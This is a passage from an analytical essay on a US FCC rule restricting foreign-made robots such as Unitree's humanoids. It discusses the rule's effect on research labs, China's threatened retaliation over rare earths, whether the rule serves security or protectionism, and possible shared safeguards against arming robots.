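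The immediate damage to laboratories looks small. They can still buy Unitree's G1 humanoid, and a company or research institution can import up to 4,000 units of an unauthorised model for testing, evaluation or product development. The FCC has proposed cutting that limit to 40, which would still be enough for most university groups. But a laboratory that now orders from a dealer might have to arrange the import itself, and it is less clear that using robots in an undergraduate class would count as testing. The lower limit would be a more serious problem for a start-up that wanted to collect training data with a hundred robots.

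The think tank supports the lower limit because it would push American companies to build a competitor to Unitree. This contradicts its claim that researchers' fears are unfounded. Laboratories will provide a market for the competitor only if they cannot get all the Chinese robots they need, and in that case some research will slow down until the competitor exists.

### China's threat to retaliate

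On 29 July Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, accused the United States of protectionism and of overstretching the idea of national security, according to *China fumes as US moves to restrict foreign-made robots, power inverters* (2026). The next day the commerce ministry said that the rule appeared non-discriminatory but in substance suppressed Chinese companies, as reported in Sputnik's *中国商务部回应美FCC先进机器人禁令* (2026). It also promised to "resolutely retaliate" if Washington persisted, according to Reuters' *China warns of retaliation if US sticks with robot ban* (2026).

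China's leverage includes rare earths and Tesla's and Nvidia's access to the Chinese market, according to *China threatens retaliation over the US robot ban* (Stan, 2026), which cites the New York Times. Rare earths matter most for robots because their motors use permanent magnets. Stieler puts China's share of the world's refining and magnet production at more than 90%, and Ghost Robotics has said it still finds Chinese magnets hard to replace. A cut in supplies would therefore hurt the companies that the FCC's measure is meant to help.

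China does not always act on such warnings quickly. In June it had also promised "necessary measures" over the 1260H list, but it had announced no specific retaliation when WilmerHale published its analysis. It had, however, retaliated the month before over American sanctions on small Chinese oil refineries.

### Security or protectionism?

The security case is strongest for robots that walk. They carry cameras and microphones into homes and factories, take instructions over a network and can move objects. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that requiring companies to store data in the United States would not be enough, since a manufacturer could still disable a robot, withhold updates or take control of it. It adds that acting now is far cheaper than replacing millions of robots later. Robert Little, formerly of the components maker Novanta, told Demaitre that a ban on individual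 companies might not be enough because the Chinese government has authority over every company that operates in China.

These arguments justify restrictions on Chinese robots, but not the same treatment of Swiss or Japanese ones. The US Commerce Department has shown that a narrower rule is possible. Its rule on connected cars applies to vehicles and parts with links to China or Russia and phases in the prohibitions over several model years.

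The FCC's test is also poorly suited to detecting the danger, because it is based on where companies build a robot and buy its parts, while all three of the cited incidents involved remote access. Sidley notes that foreign design does not disqualify a robot. A robot built in an American factory from American parts could therefore run software written abroad and stay outside the entry. Models that were already on sale when researchers found the flaws can remain on sale, but a safer successor from the same company needs approval to enter the market.

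The supply-chain argument fits the rule better, because counting domestic parts and asking applicants for construction plans make sense if the aim is to have factories in the United States. Supporters acknowledge this aim fairly openly. The Foundation for American Innovation calls the decision primarily a security measure but praises its "force as industrial policy", and takes the inclusion of allies as a sign that the Pentagon had industry in mind. China's charge of protectionism is therefore largely correct about the method, though the security concern about Chinese robots is genuine.

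Restricting imports may not produce a competitive American robot industry either. Stieler gives the example of consumer drones. After years of restrictions on DJI, the United States still has no competitive mass-market maker, and the American company Skydio left the consumer market in 2023. A ban on finished robots also does not directly address American makers' need for imported magnets, batteries and gearboxes.

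### Common rules between rivals

Boston Dynamics, ANYbotics and Unitree get no benefit under the American measures from having signed the 2022 letter. For a conditional approval, the Pentagon requires information about a company's ownership, supply chains and factories, but not about whether it forbids arming its robots. ANYbotics needs an exemption for its next Swiss-built robot, but a company that arms its robots needs none if it builds them in the United States from enough American parts.

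The measures also remove a reason for Unitree to discourage the arming of its robots. American customers were one of the few groups that could have punished the company for ignoring the problem, but its new models now face exclusion from the US market whatever it does about weapons. The 1260H list gives it little more incentive. The Pentagon removed the ten companies that came off the list in June because it found that they did not operate in the United States, not because they had cut ties with the Chinese army.

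This loss of influence may be small. Rueben Scriven of the research firm Interact Analysis told Demaitre that most Chinese humanoid makers had not yet entered the American market and were focusing on Asia. Unitree had also done little in public to enforce its promise while the market was open.

Technical safeguards are a harder problem. Boston Dynamics reserves the right to switch off a Spot robot if a buyer uses it as a weapon. But a Chinese company that could remotely disable an armed robot in Texas could also disable an unarmed one in a power station, which is close to what American officials say they fear. Chinese officials would presumably object to American companies having the same power. Makers in the two countries could still agree on safeguards that work without a network connection, such as recoil detection, if they could make it reliable.

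The Pentagon could use conditional approvals to support a common rule, for example by requiring foreign makers to ban weapons in their sales contracts. That condition would be strange, since the US armed forces have themselves been testing rifles on four-legged robots.
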